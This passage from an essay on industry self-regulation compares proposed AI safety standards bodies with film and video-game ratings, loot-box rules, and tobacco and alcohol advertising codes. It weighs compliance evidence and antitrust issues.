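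The day before Gomez's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He also wanted AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The same article reported that the three labs had already been discussing a joint body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's planned name is SAFA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

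Gomez's main historical example is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave official standing to the ratings of three firms, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The SEC later approved several more firms, but mergers absorbed them, and by 2000 there were again only three. Those three later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. The SEC's policy protected the raters from competition, and the companies whose securities they graded paid their fees. The example is therefore a better warning about who should test AI models than about whether testing would drive out small developers.

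In September 2026 it was too early to know whether SAFA would raise rivals' costs. It came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test the most powerful systems before release, with "substantial" funding, mostly from industry. Equal fees would burden Cohere much more than Google, as in the audit example, while fees based on revenue would not. If the body tested only the most capable models, smaller developers might pay nothing.

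Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules had a firmer basis, because three companies were planning a body that might judge their competitors as well as themselves. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favour private standards for AI but want an open process with many kinds of participants. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended adding governments and civil society to a standards process that AI executives had proposed to the G7. Either change would make it harder for the largest labs to write rules that suited only them.

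No lab needed SAFA's approval to reach customers in September, but some proposals could lead to a similar requirement. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for an international forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A forum that could deny companies access to leading models would have power over them much like that of the comics wholesalers over EC. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns against letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research they may do.

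A joint slowdown would raise a harder antitrust problem than a testing standard, because labs that agreed to release models less often would be restricting output, as the broadcasters did when they limited advertising time. Under the *Fashion Originators' Guild* decision, a good purpose might not protect them. Labs that sincerely want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for an antitrust exemption, but the same exemption could help them limit competition.

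Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries and might have to pay for testing. His charge would be stronger if the labs included Cohere's models in the tests and insisted on equal fees, and weaker if the tests mostly found dangerous capabilities in the founders' own models and delayed their release.

### Models that anyone can download

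Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and modify it. A developer that gives a model away may have little revenue to pay for an audit. Other people may also make many modified versions, and few of these people could afford to have each version tested.

These developers could not meet some rules however much they spent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw a faulty version, but a developer cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded. A code that required every lab to monitor its users would therefore in effect ban downloadable models, even if it never mentioned them, while companies that sell access through their own servers could comply fairly easily. The rule might still be justified, because users can train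 a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

Such a code would be easier to judge if its rules described the harm to prevent instead of how to prevent it. For example, a rule could say that a model must not give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, even after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Developers of downloadable models might be able to meet this rule by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A rule that every user must have an account would exclude these developers even if their models were harmless.

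Enforcement would also be harder than it was for comics, which had to pass through 13 distributors. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can share it, including from a country whose developers have not joined the code. Cloud companies and hosting sites could refuse models without a seal, and cautious customers such as banks might avoid them. But a criminal who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Developers of models without a seal might then lose much of their legitimate business without the code stopping the misuse it was meant to prevent.

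## Labels instead of bans: film and video-game ratings

The Comics Code and Hollywood's Production Code required everything their members sold to be suitable for children. Under a rating system, producers can sell almost anything, but they label it, and shops or cinemas refuse some of it to children. American film companies switched to ratings in 1968, and video-game makers adopted them in 1994.

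### Why a rating costs producers less

Suppose a film would earn $50 million uncut and $40 million without its most violent scenes. A code that bans those scenes costs the studio $10 million. Under a rating system, the studio can release the uncut film with a label that keeps out unaccompanied children. The studio will accept the label if it would reduce ticket revenue by $4 million, but can still cut the scenes if the loss would be $15 million. As long as the cut version gets an unrestricted rating, the system never costs the studio more than the ban would, apart from the fee for the rating.

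Producers also have less to gain from cheating. In 1932 a studio could profit by filming what its competitors had agreed to leave out, but under ratings it can make the same film openly and accept the label. Breen could enforce the Production Code by dealing with a few studios, whereas ratings restrict children's access only if staff at cinemas and shops check ages and refuse sales.

### The film ratings of 1968

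On 22 April 1968 the Supreme Court decided two cases about what children may see. In *Ginsberg v. New York* it upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold a 16-year-old magazines that were legal for adults. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* it struck down Dallas's system for classifying films, but only because the standards were too vague. A state or city could therefore keep sexual films from children if it defined them clearly enough.

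The film companies' trade association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), announced its own ratings that autumn. Its president, Jack Valenti, later named the Court's decisions among the reasons. The original ratings were G for everyone, M for mature audiences, R for films children could see only with an adult, and X for films they could not see at all. The ratings have no legal force, and lower courts have generally refused to let governments give them any.

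The industry pays a board of parents to rate films. They watch each film in full, discuss it and decide its rating by majority vote. A producer who dislikes the rating can re-edit the film and resubmit it, or appeal to a separate board drawn largely from the studios and cinemas.

The most restrictive label, X, worked much like the old ban. The MPAA had not trademarked it, so pornographers put it on their own films, and many cinemas and newspapers then refused X-rated films or their advertisements. Studios usually cut a film until it got an R. In 1990 the MPAA replaced the X with a trademarked rating, NC-17, but most studios avoided that too.

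The standards for lower ratings have loosened over time. The MPAA added the PG-13 rating in 1984, after parents complained about violence in *Gremlins* and an Indiana Jones film, both rated PG. PG-13 warns parents but lets a child of any age buy a ticket. In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard reported that in several rating categories, films contained more violence, sex and swearing in 2003 than in 1992. In 2013 the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues found that gun violence in popular PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985 and had recently matched or exceeded the level in R-rated films.

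Some drift is deliberate, because the board tries to reflect parents' current views, which change. But studios also want the mildest rating they can get, and nobody has separated the two influences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, reported in *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) that studios had advertised violent PG-13 films on children's channels and tested one on children as young as seven. A food company had promoted another such film on 170 million packages. The FTC called this an "end run" around parents. The MPAA argued that PG-13 sets no age limit and that many PG-13 films suit younger children.

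### A deadline for the game makers

In December 1993 senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games, including *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight could tear out the loser's spine. The Roanoke Times reported that Kohl told the industry's witnesses, "if you don't do something about it, we will". Lieberman called a rating system the least the industry could do and would have preferred games without the gore.

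The *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, introduced in the U.S. Senate that February, would have given a five-member commission a year to help the industry develop voluntary ratings. The commission would have closed if it found the ratings adequate; otherwise, it could have required makers and sellers to tell buyers about violence and sex in games. The bill also exempted joint work on ratings from antitrust law, except for any agreement that led to a boycott.

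This is close to the deadline recommended in the bargaining models, since game makers could gain little by prolonging the talks. But the threat was weaker because the commission was to close by the end of 1996 whatever happened. It would have had less than two years to write rules, and the bill did not name anyone to enforce them afterwards.

The game makers had little reason to delay, because labels cost little and the bill required nothing more. The senators said they would withdraw the bill if the industry regulated itself, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Nintendo, Sega and others in the industry, which had sales of about $5 billion a year, had started on separate labels and by July planned to combine them. Their trade association created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that September, and Congress never passed the bill.

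### How the game board works

A game can take fifty hours to finish, so the ESRB's raters do not play it before rating it. The publisher answers a questionnaire and submits video of the most violent, sexual or otherwise sensitive scenes. At least three raters watch the video and recommend an age category, such as E for everyone, T for teenagers or M for 17 and over. They also choose short descriptions of the content, such as "Blood and Gore". As with films, the publisher can change the game and resubmit it, or appeal.

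This procedure depends on publishers being honest, so the board punishes those that hide content. Fines can reach $1 million, but a new rating after release can cost more. In 2005, players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene. The board changed the rating from M to Adults Only, and major chains removed the game from their shelves because they did not stock Adults Only games.

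Retailers were also the reason publishers submitted games for rating. *Congressional Senate Testimony from ESRB President Patricia Vance* states that after ten years, virtually every game sold in the country had a rating and most retailers refused to stock games without one. Console makers required ratings too. A shop that refuses unrated games loses few sales, because nearly all games have ratings. But refusing to sell an M-rated game to a 14-year-old means losing that sale, and for years few shops refused.

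### Sending children to buy

After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The FTC published its first findings in *Commission Calls for Additional Industry Steps to Improve Existing Rating Systems* in September 2000. Companies had aimed 35 of 44 violent R-rated films, 83 of 118 violent M-rated games and all 55 recordings with explicit-content labels at children under 17.

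The agency also sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without a parent to buy these products, and repeated this over the next 12 years. The table shows the percentage who succeeded. The 2006 figures for films and music come from eSchool News' *FTC violent content still marketed to kids* (2009), and the rest from the FTC.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Music with explicit-content label |
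|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | just under 50 | – | 85 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

These surveys are the best direct measure of compliance with any code discussed so far, because they record what sellers did when they did not know anyone was checking. They also show that labels achieve little by themselves. In 2000, six years after the game board was founded, children could still buy M-rated games 85% of the time, and almost half the cinemas let the children in even though film ratings were 32 years old.

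The improvement in games is probably a little smaller than it looks. For the "2006" figure, the FTC visited 406 stores in 43 states between October 2005 and January 2006. It reported that national chains sold games to 35% of the children, and local and regional sellers to 63%. The 2008 games results, which the FTC broke down by retailer (Federal Trade Commission, 2008), cover only large chains. A fairer comparison between the two surveys is therefore a fall from 35% to 20%, rather than from 42% to 20%. Sales of music and DVDs to children may not have jumped in 2009, because the FTC visited small retailers more often that year than their market share justified. Weighting by market share lowers the figure for R-rated DVDs from 54% to 42%.

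The 2010–11 result for games also has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, because it is based on 278 attempts. The fall from 85% to 13% is far too large for any of these problems to explain.

### Why the same shop refused games but sold films

In 2008 Best Buy refused 80% of the children who tried to buy M-rated games, but only 47% of those who tried to buy explicit music and 38% of those who tried to buy R-rated DVDs. In 2012, according to the FTC, Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who tried to buy them. Many of the same cashiers sold all of these products, so a general habit of checking ages cannot explain why each store refused game sales more often.

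Part of the explanation is that nearly all game retailers had tills that prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Only three of the DVD retailers the FTC examined in 2009 had tills that did this for R-rated films. Most game retailers also belonged to a council run by the ESRB, which sent its own undercover shoppers to members' stores twice a year. The game industry had the strictest advertising rules as well. The ESRB banned publishers from aiming advertisements for M-rated games at teenagers and fined those that did, while the music industry declined to adopt any such rule.

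Legislators also threatened game retailers more directly. In 2005 Hillary Clinton, Lieberman and Evan Bayh introduced a federal bill to fine store managers who sold M-rated games to children, as GameSpot's *Game-restriction bill submitted to congress* reported. California passed its own law that year. Shops improved most between 2003, when they sold to 69% of the children, and 2008. But retailers were introducing tills with prompts at the same time, possibly because of the bills, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from each.

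Publicity seems to have helped as well. The Entertainment Merchants Association, a trade body for retailers, recalled in its *FTC Survey* that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the results in 2000. The FTC named the chains that did badly. In 2009 these included Toys "R" Us, which had sold M-rated games to 44% of the children who tried to buy them. In the next survey the figure was 10%, but that was based on only 31 attempts, so some of the drop could be luck. Music retailers also sold to fewer of the children, 47% in 2012 compared with 72% in 2009, although they faced no threat of a law like California's.

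Studios also got around the film ratings by releasing DVDs with extra scenes that they never submitted to the board, and some advertised the lack of a rating. These versions outsold the rated ones by as much as eight to one. In an FTC survey, nearly six in ten parents were concerned about this practice, and many did not know that unrated versions might contain more adult material.

### *Brown* and the end of the threat over violence

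California's law barred shops from selling or renting violent games to children. In June 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court held that games had the same free-speech protection as books and films, and that the power to restrict children's access to sexual material, which it had upheld in 1968, did not extend to violence. It also doubted the law's purpose because California had not restricted violent cartoons.

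The success of the rating system counted against California's law. Citing FTC surveys, the Court found that the ESRB's ratings already did much of what the state wanted to do for parents. In a passage that the Mercatus Center quotes, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control was too small to justify the law. The industry had weakened the threat of legislation by complying with its own code, and a state that wanted to pass a similar law would now have to overcome a constitutional ruling.

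Shops kept refusing to sell M-rated games to most children after the ruling, at least at first. In the FTC's next survey, conducted between April and June 2012, 13% of the children were able to buy them, the same share as before the ruling. This suggests that fear of a law was not the only reason shops refused children. The tills and training were already in place, so a shop lost little more than the sale when it turned a child away. Large chains also had reason to fear angry parents.

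A year is too short to show whether compliance lasted, and checks at shop counters have become a less useful measure of it. In 2009 the FTC tried to buy M-rated games from six retailers' websites using gift cards, which children could get for cash, and succeeded on all six. Three of the sites asked buyers to certify their age, but a child could lie. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

### Loot boxes

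An M rating costs a publisher some sales to children, but adults can still buy the game. Loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for, are a harder test of a rating board because they make money from players of every age. In the football game *EA Sports FC*, for example, players can buy packs of randomly chosen footballers for their team.

Critics compare loot boxes to gambling. Surveys have repeatedly found that people with gambling problems spend more on them, but this does not establish which causes which. In 2017 the ESRB said it did not consider loot boxes gambling. GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot boxes aren't gambling* pointed out that the industry's trade association owns the board. PEGI, the ratings body for most of Europe, left the question to gambling regulators.

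In 2020 the ESRB introduced a notice for game packaging. According to ESRB's *In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)*, the notice avoided the term "loot box" because fewer than a third of parents had heard of loot boxes and knew what they were. The notice did not change a game's age category, which shops use to decide whether to refuse a sale to a child, so a football game with loot boxes stayed on sale to everyone.

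Leon Xiao, a lawyer at the IT University of Copenhagen, examined 100 popular games on Google's app store that were known to contain loot boxes, and 71 lacked the loot-box label, according to Yirka (2023). Xiao had decided in advance to count 95% compliance as success, according to a review by Peer Community in Registered Reports. App stores are much harder to police than shops because developers get ratings by filling in an online questionnaire, and nobody checks most of the answers before release. PEGI (2026) counts several hundred thousand games in mobile stores, many of them constantly changing.

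American regulators have acted under existing law. In January 2025 the maker of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had broken a children's privacy law and misled players about the cost and odds of loot-box prizes. It also agreed to block purchases by children under 16 without a parent's consent, according to ICPEN's *FTC takes action against Genshin Impact Game Developer*. The settlement applied only to that company and did not change the ratings.

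Germany amended its youth-protection law, and from 2023 its ratings body, the USK, took features such as loot boxes into account when it set age ratings. About one in three affected games got a higher rating, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). PEGI followed in June 2026, saying it wanted to match the German standards, and now rates new games with loot boxes at least 16. In October it began to re-rate existing download-only games, and VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) lists those two among the first. In Britain and other countries that have written PEGI ratings into law, shops cannot legally sell games rated 16 to younger children.

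The ESRB refused to follow PEGI in letting loot boxes affect age ratings. It told a trade newsletter in March 2026 that basing the rating on anything except a game's content might confuse parents, as Carcasole reported in *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*. *EA Sports FC* would therefore remain rated "Everyone" in the United States. PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, told the same newsletter that the concern was reasonable, according to Kotaku. A single age rating that covers both violence and spending gives parents less detail about either.

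But the ESRB could raise the age rating for games with loot boxes and print the reason next to it, as PEGI does with "Paid random items". Its refusal also protects a large source of its members' income. Many publishers sell the same games in the United States and Europe, and the European ratings rose only after one large country changed its law. American legislators have proposed several bills on loot boxes, as Xiao notes in *An Empirical Comparison of Video Game Companies' Compliance with Industry Self-Regulation*, but have found the practice hard to regulate. *Brown* may be less of an obstacle here than it was for violence, because a limit on selling random prizes to children would regulate a purchase rather than a game's content.

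It is too early to know whether the European change will reduce what children spend. Children can download *Pokémon Go* for free without showing identification, so the new rating will matter mainly where parents have set a phone or console to block games rated above a certain age.

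## Codes that avert a law without reducing the harm: tobacco and alcohol advertising

Game ratings helped defeat California's law, but by then most shops were refusing to sell violent games to children. Cigarette and alcohol companies have also pointed to their codes when governments proposed restrictions, but there is much less evidence that those codes protected anyone.

Pre-emptive self-regulation is meant to remove the reason for passing a law. In the bargaining model, firms look for the cheapest code that makes the law less likely, whether or not the code reduces the harm. The battery makers' warning label was such a code, and critics of AI companies' voluntary pledges worry that the pledges will displace laws in the same way.

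### How to tell what a code is for

Companies rarely say in public that they wrote a code to stop a law, so the best evidence comes from their internal documents. In 2000, health officials discussed an advertising ban with Lebanon's health minister. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes the industry's planned response. The companies would decide together which marketing practices they could give up, "preferably voluntarily", and would keep a "list of reasonable concessions" ready in case a law looked likely. They hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many years.

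Indian cigarette makers promoted a voluntary code before the health ministry introduced an advertising bill in December 1994, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*. But they rejected the rules proposed by India's advertising standards council, which banned celebrity testimonials.

Timing is weaker evidence. It can show that a threat prompted a code, but not that firms meant to do as little as possible, because nearly every body described so far, including INPO, appeared soon after a threat. Rules against things that no firm is doing are stronger evidence, because they require no firm to change what it does. American cigarette companies gave up advertising in college newspapers in 1963, and their 1964 code then banned it. Even so, the ban may have been meant to stop companies from resuming the advertising.

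A code can avert a law without being bad for the public. In the 1970s Brazil's military dictatorship planned to require an official stamp on every advertisement before publication, which would have been a form of censorship. The advertising industry wrote a code instead, and by 1978 it had persuaded regulators to shelve the plan (Noel, Lazzarini and colleagues, 2017, *Alcohol industry self-regulation*).

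### The Cigarette Advertising Code

On 11 January 1964 a committee headed by the US Surgeon General reported that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer and raised the overall death rate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements, and held hearings in March. Within a month, according to EBSCO, the industry announced its own code. TIME called it "a clear attempt to forestall" the FTC's controls, or at least soften them. The nine companies had discussed a code before the Surgeon General's report, after checking that the Justice Department would not bring an antitrust case.

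*Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius 1966), a master's thesis on the code, reprints its text. As written, the code was stricter than Hollywood's Production Code. An administrator with no financial interest in tobacco had to approve advertisements before companies used them, and no board of executives could overrule the decision. The administrator could also charge a company up to $100,000 for each violation. The companies gave the job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey.

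The code banned cigarette advertising in programmes and publications "directed primarily to persons under twenty-one years of age". Models had to be at least 25 and look it, and athletes could not appear as smokers. Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. They could still show attractive, healthy-looking smokers, as long as nothing suggested that smoking had made them attractive or healthy.

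Health claims needed Meyner's approval. This limit also suited the companies, because it kept any one brand from reminding smokers of the danger. Pontius writes that in the early 1950s each brand had advertised itself as less harmful than the others. By July 1953 cigarette consumption was 11% lower than a year before, and people in the trade blamed the advertisements for frightening smokers. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee 1985), a working paper by an FTC economist, calls the episode "tobacco's self-inflicted injury".

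This rule also led Lorillard, one of the six largest manufacturers, to resign from the code. In March 1966 the FTC told companies that they could state how much tar and nicotine their cigarettes produced, but Meyner refused to accept the change. His power to impose a $100,000 charge was of little use against a company that could leave the code and still advertise. Broadcasters could have refused its advertisements, but cigarettes brought in about 8% of television's advertising revenue. The public may not have lost by Lorillard's departure, since the company wanted to tell smokers more about its cigarettes than the code allowed.

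Pontius studied cigarette advertising from 1950 to 1965 and concluded that the code had not changed the advertisements' "main thrust". Federal agencies later found much the same. A 1969 notice from the Federal Communications Commission, *In the Matter of Amendment of Part*, cites the Federal Trade Commission's reviews of advertisements from 1964 and from 1967–68. In both periods, the advertisements presented smoking as satisfying, linked it with desirable things and played down the risk.

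According to the notice, television viewers saw cigarette commercials 13.3 billion times in January 1968, counting each commercial once for every person watching. Children aged 2 to 11 accounted for about 13% of these viewings and teenagers for another 10%, or roughly 3 billion viewings by people under 18. Both groups' exposure had risen over the previous year. The companies could reach children and teenagers without breaking the code because both groups watched many programmes that were not primarily for them.

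### How much time the code bought

The FTC adopted its rule in June 1964 despite the code, but Congress overrode the rule the next year. Congress required a warning on packs from January 1966 but barred the FTC and the states from requiring one in advertisements until July 1969. According to *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron 1979), advertisements did not have to carry a warning until 1971. The FTC's rule would have taken effect in 1965, so the companies delayed warnings in advertisements by about six years.

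It is uncertain how much of that delay the code caused. EBSCO describes the code as a signal to Congress that the industry was willing to regulate itself and that the FTC was an obstacle to this. But the companies were also lobbying Congress at the time, and tobacco-growing states had their own reasons to resist the FTC. Doron adds that the warning on packs helped protect the companies against lawsuits from smokers.

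Despite the delay, a different agency, the FCC, ruled in 1967 that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give significant time to the case against smoking. From 1968 to 1970 stations broadcast anti-smoking messages in free airtime worth about $50 million a year. Cigarette consumption per person aged 14 and over fell by an average of 2.6% a year, faster than it had since 1964.

In February 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. That July the industry's spokesman, Joseph Cullman, offered to withdraw them by September 1970 if Congress granted an antitrust exemption. Broadcasters had suggested phasing the commercials out over four years, but the cigarette companies rejected this as too slow. Congress passed a ban in 1970 that took effect on 2 January 1971.

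### Who gained from the broadcast ban

Doron argues that the cigarette companies benefited from the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. Without cigarette commercials to answer, stations no longer had to broadcast the anti-smoking messages. The companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and new firms found it harder to enter the market without national television advertising. Over the next five years, total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year.

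The increase in sales is the weakest part of this argument. Doron compares consumption per person before the ban with total sales after it, and total sales rise with the population even if nobody smokes more. Doron also assumes that advertising only moves smokers between brands, citing a tobacco executive who said so. But Cullman's offer is hard to explain unless the companies expected to lose little by leaving television. In a 1968 report, a stockbroker had told investors that a ban would increase the companies' earnings.

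West German manufacturers made a similar calculation. A 1969 British American Tobacco memo, described in *Inhaling Democracy*, records that they would give up television advertising if pressure for legislation became too great. The law West Germany passed in 1974 banned television and radio advertising but was much milder than the industry had expected.

### Spirits on the air

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Unlike the cigarette makers' promise about college newspapers, this restriction was costly because brewers competed for the same drinkers and advertised on television. For much of this period the broadcasters' code also barred advertisements for spirits, so a distiller that abandoned the restriction would have struggled to buy airtime. The broadcasters dropped their code in the early 1980s after the antitrust case over advertising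 minutes.

In 1996 Seagram broadcast a liquor advertisement, and the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), ended the industry's voluntary abstention from broadcast advertising. President Clinton asked the FCC to investigate, the FCC's chairman called for a ban, and Representative Joseph Kennedy II introduced several bills. DISCUS responded with a revised code of 26 provisions on responsible advertising. The Beer Institute, the brewers' association, adopted a code a year later. The distillers had replaced their complete ban on broadcast advertising with rules about its content, and Congress still did not pass a law. The threat of legislation was limited in any case, because American courts protect truthful advertising as free speech.

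In 1985 a vice-president of Anheuser-Busch asked Congress to accept "vigorous industry self-regulation" instead of a ban or compulsory counter-advertising. Compulsory counter-advertising had preceded the fall in cigarette consumption. Noel, Lazzarini and colleagues note that industry executives at the same hearing said advertising had no effect on young people, while also describing how their codes protected children from it.

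### What a 71.6% adult audience allows

Alcohol codes usually let companies advertise only where people old enough to drink make up a minimum share of the audience. A model code from the industry's international body sets the minimum at 70%, and the Beer Institute's code sets it at 71.6%. Noel and colleagues point out that these figures match the share of Americans aged 21 or over in the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

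The 71.6% threshold allows up to 28.4% of an audience to be under 21, so an advertisement with 10 million viewers can reach 2.84 million people under that age. In 2010, a beer company could have advertised on a programme watched by the entire US population, about 88 million of whom were under 21.

The limit is looser than it looks, because the national figure includes babies and small children, who watch few programmes made for adults. Companies sometimes buy advertising using audience figures that leave out everyone under 12. Among Americans aged 12 and over, about 15% are under 21. People aged 12 to 20 could make up almost twice that share of a programme's audience, and the programme would still qualify.

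A limit on the percentage of viewers below the drinking age also does not limit their number. Suppose that a football match has 20 million viewers, 15% of them under 21, and a teenage drama has 200,000 viewers, half of them under 21. A brewer that moved its advertisement from the drama to the match would go from breaking the code to complying with it, while its underage audience would rise from 100,000 to 3 million.

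*Industry Self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) is a systematic review of 96 publications. Its main finding comes from the 57 that measured exposure. Compliance with the industry's limits on the under-age share of an advertisement's audience had improved over time, yet young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown. The FTC found that 99.5% of online alcohol advertisements met the industry's limit in the first half of 2011. Noel, Babor and Robaina recommend basing the limit on the population that audience figures cover, which would cut the permitted under-age share to about 15% where the figures start at age 12.

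### The Portman Group and alcopops

British ministers threatened the alcohol industry twice in quick succession. The Portman Group, a body funded by drinks companies, published a code on the naming, packaging and promotion of alcohol in April 1996. The government and the public were worried at the time about alcopops, sweet alcoholic drinks whose packaging often appealed to children. A year later, a survey of 700 children in seven schools found that 59% drank alcopops. Ministers demanded "swift action" and said they were prepared to go further.

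The Portman Group then issued a stricter code, which banned childlike lettering and actors under 25 and set up an independent panel to hear complaints. The government's working group decided not to recommend a ban, partly because of the new code. The renewed threat had produced stronger rules, but neither the rules nor the decision is evidence of whether children drank less.

In 2010 a committee of MPs concluded that self-regulation of alcohol advertising was failing to protect young people, but the government kept it in its 2012 alcohol strategy, according to Boniface and colleagues (2021).

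### Whether companies follow the codes

Nineteen of the studies that Noel, Babor and Robaina reviewed checked advertisements against a code, and every one found violations. Fifteen concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it was effective. Five studies reported that 100% of advertisements broke the code, but their samples were made up of advertisements already suspected of breaking it. Studies that used random samples or complete sets of advertisements found violation rates of 12.3% to 86% on television and 0% to 52% in magazines. One British study of digital marketing found a rate of 74.1%.

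Three studies of advertisements in American magazines found code violations in about 0% to 4% of them, while an American study of televised beer advertisements found violations in 35% to 74%. The rates vary so much partly because the rules are vague. The industry's model code says advertising should not suggest that alcohol improves physical or mental ability. A company can read this as forbidding only an explicit claim, while a health researcher may object to any advertisement that shows drinkers doing well at sport. The Beer Institute tells brewers to judge their advertisements as a reasonable adult would, even when the rule is meant to protect teenagers.

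The reviewers were not entirely independent of the evidence, since Noel or Babor helped to write at least five of the 19 studies. The complaints record offers a separate check. Noel and Babor (2016), in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing*, collected these results:

| Complaints | Period | Number | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, advertisements that members of the public judged in breach | 1986–87 | 16 | 1 |
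| Australia, advertisements that experts judged in breach | 2004–05 | 14 | 0 |
| Denmark, from an alcohol policy group | 2000–05 | 59 | 37 |
| US Beer Institute, from citizens and watchdog groups | 2006–14 | 14 | 1 |
| DISCUS, mostly from within the industry | 2008–15 | 40 | 27 |

DISCUS looks strict by comparison, but earlier data suggest that it was stricter with some companies than others. Between 2004 and 2007 it was 12.7 times more likely to uphold a complaint from within the industry than one from outside. It was three times more likely to find against a company with no seat on its board. Competitors may write better complaints because they know the code, but the pattern would also fit members using the code against their rivals. Noel and Babor found no case in which a self-regulatory body punished a violation with more than withdrawal of the advertisement, which may come after the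 campaign has ended.

Checking advertisements before publication seems to do more. Canadian reviewers examined 5,200 alcohol advertisements in 1998, required changes to 44% and rejected another 12%.

Online, the codes depend largely on asking people their age. Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies in *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* and found these checks largely ineffective. In one study, researchers using fictitious under-age accounts could view and comment on alcohol companies' posts on Instagram and Twitter. Facebook did better in several tests, so the failure is not purely technical.

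### The industry's reply

The Alcohol Information Partnership, funded by eight drinks companies, responded to the reviews of 2017 by defending self-regulation. Its director said in BeverageDaily's *Addiction supplement on alcohol marketing* (2017) that self-regulation was "clearly" working because total, harmful and under-age drinking had all been falling in Britain. The director added that self-regulation handled most complaints within 3 to 30 working days at no cost to taxpayers, and that court cases would be slower and more expensive.

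The argument about speed is reasonable for deciding individual complaints, though a government agency could decide them quickly too. The fall in drinking is weaker evidence, because drinking might have fallen without the codes, or fallen faster with a law. But critics have not shown that the codes fail to reduce drinking either. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (2025), which assesses earlier reviews, found no sound evidence either way. *Association between exposure to digital alcohol marketing and alcohol use* (2025) combined studies and found that people who saw more of this marketing, especially adolescents, were more likely to drink, though some may have seen more of it because they already drank.

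A comparison with laws largely supports the critics of self-regulation. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed evaluations of rules on tobacco, alcohol, unhealthy food and pollution in wealthy countries. The evaluators judged 93% of 27 self-regulatory schemes ineffective and 64% of 90 government rules effective. But self-regulation was most common for food and alcohol, while governments more often regulated tobacco and pollution directly, so part of the gap may reflect what was being regulated. Most of the evaluations measured things like compliance or exposure, and only seven reported health outcomes.

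Statutes can leave less room for argument about what an advertisement suggests. France's Loi Évin of 1991 restricts alcohol advertising largely to facts about the product and its maker, and keeps most of it off television. An industry body nevertheless counted 103 alcohol advertisements that broke the law in 2006.

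## A threat of prosecution instead of a new law: the UK Internet Watch Foundation

British internet providers faced possible prosecution in 1996, whereas cigarette and alcohol companies had feared new laws. Distributing indecent images of children was already a crime, and the police believed that the providers might be committing it. The industry responded by creating the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which still runs Britain's hotline for reporting such images.

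### How prosecution differs from a bill

The police do not need a majority, as the supporters of a bill do, and they can act against a single company at once. This makes free-riding much riskier. In the ten-firm example, a firm that left the code raised the chance of a law by 3 percentage points and bore a tenth of the cost. Suppose the police can prosecute any firm that leaves, and a conviction would cost it 10 million. Leaving still saves the firm 3 million, so it gains only if leaving raises its chance of conviction by less than 30 percentage points. One firm's departure is unlikely to raise the chance of a law by that much, but a firm that alone refuses a written request from the police may well raise its own risk of conviction by 30 points, and its managers may also have to fear prison.

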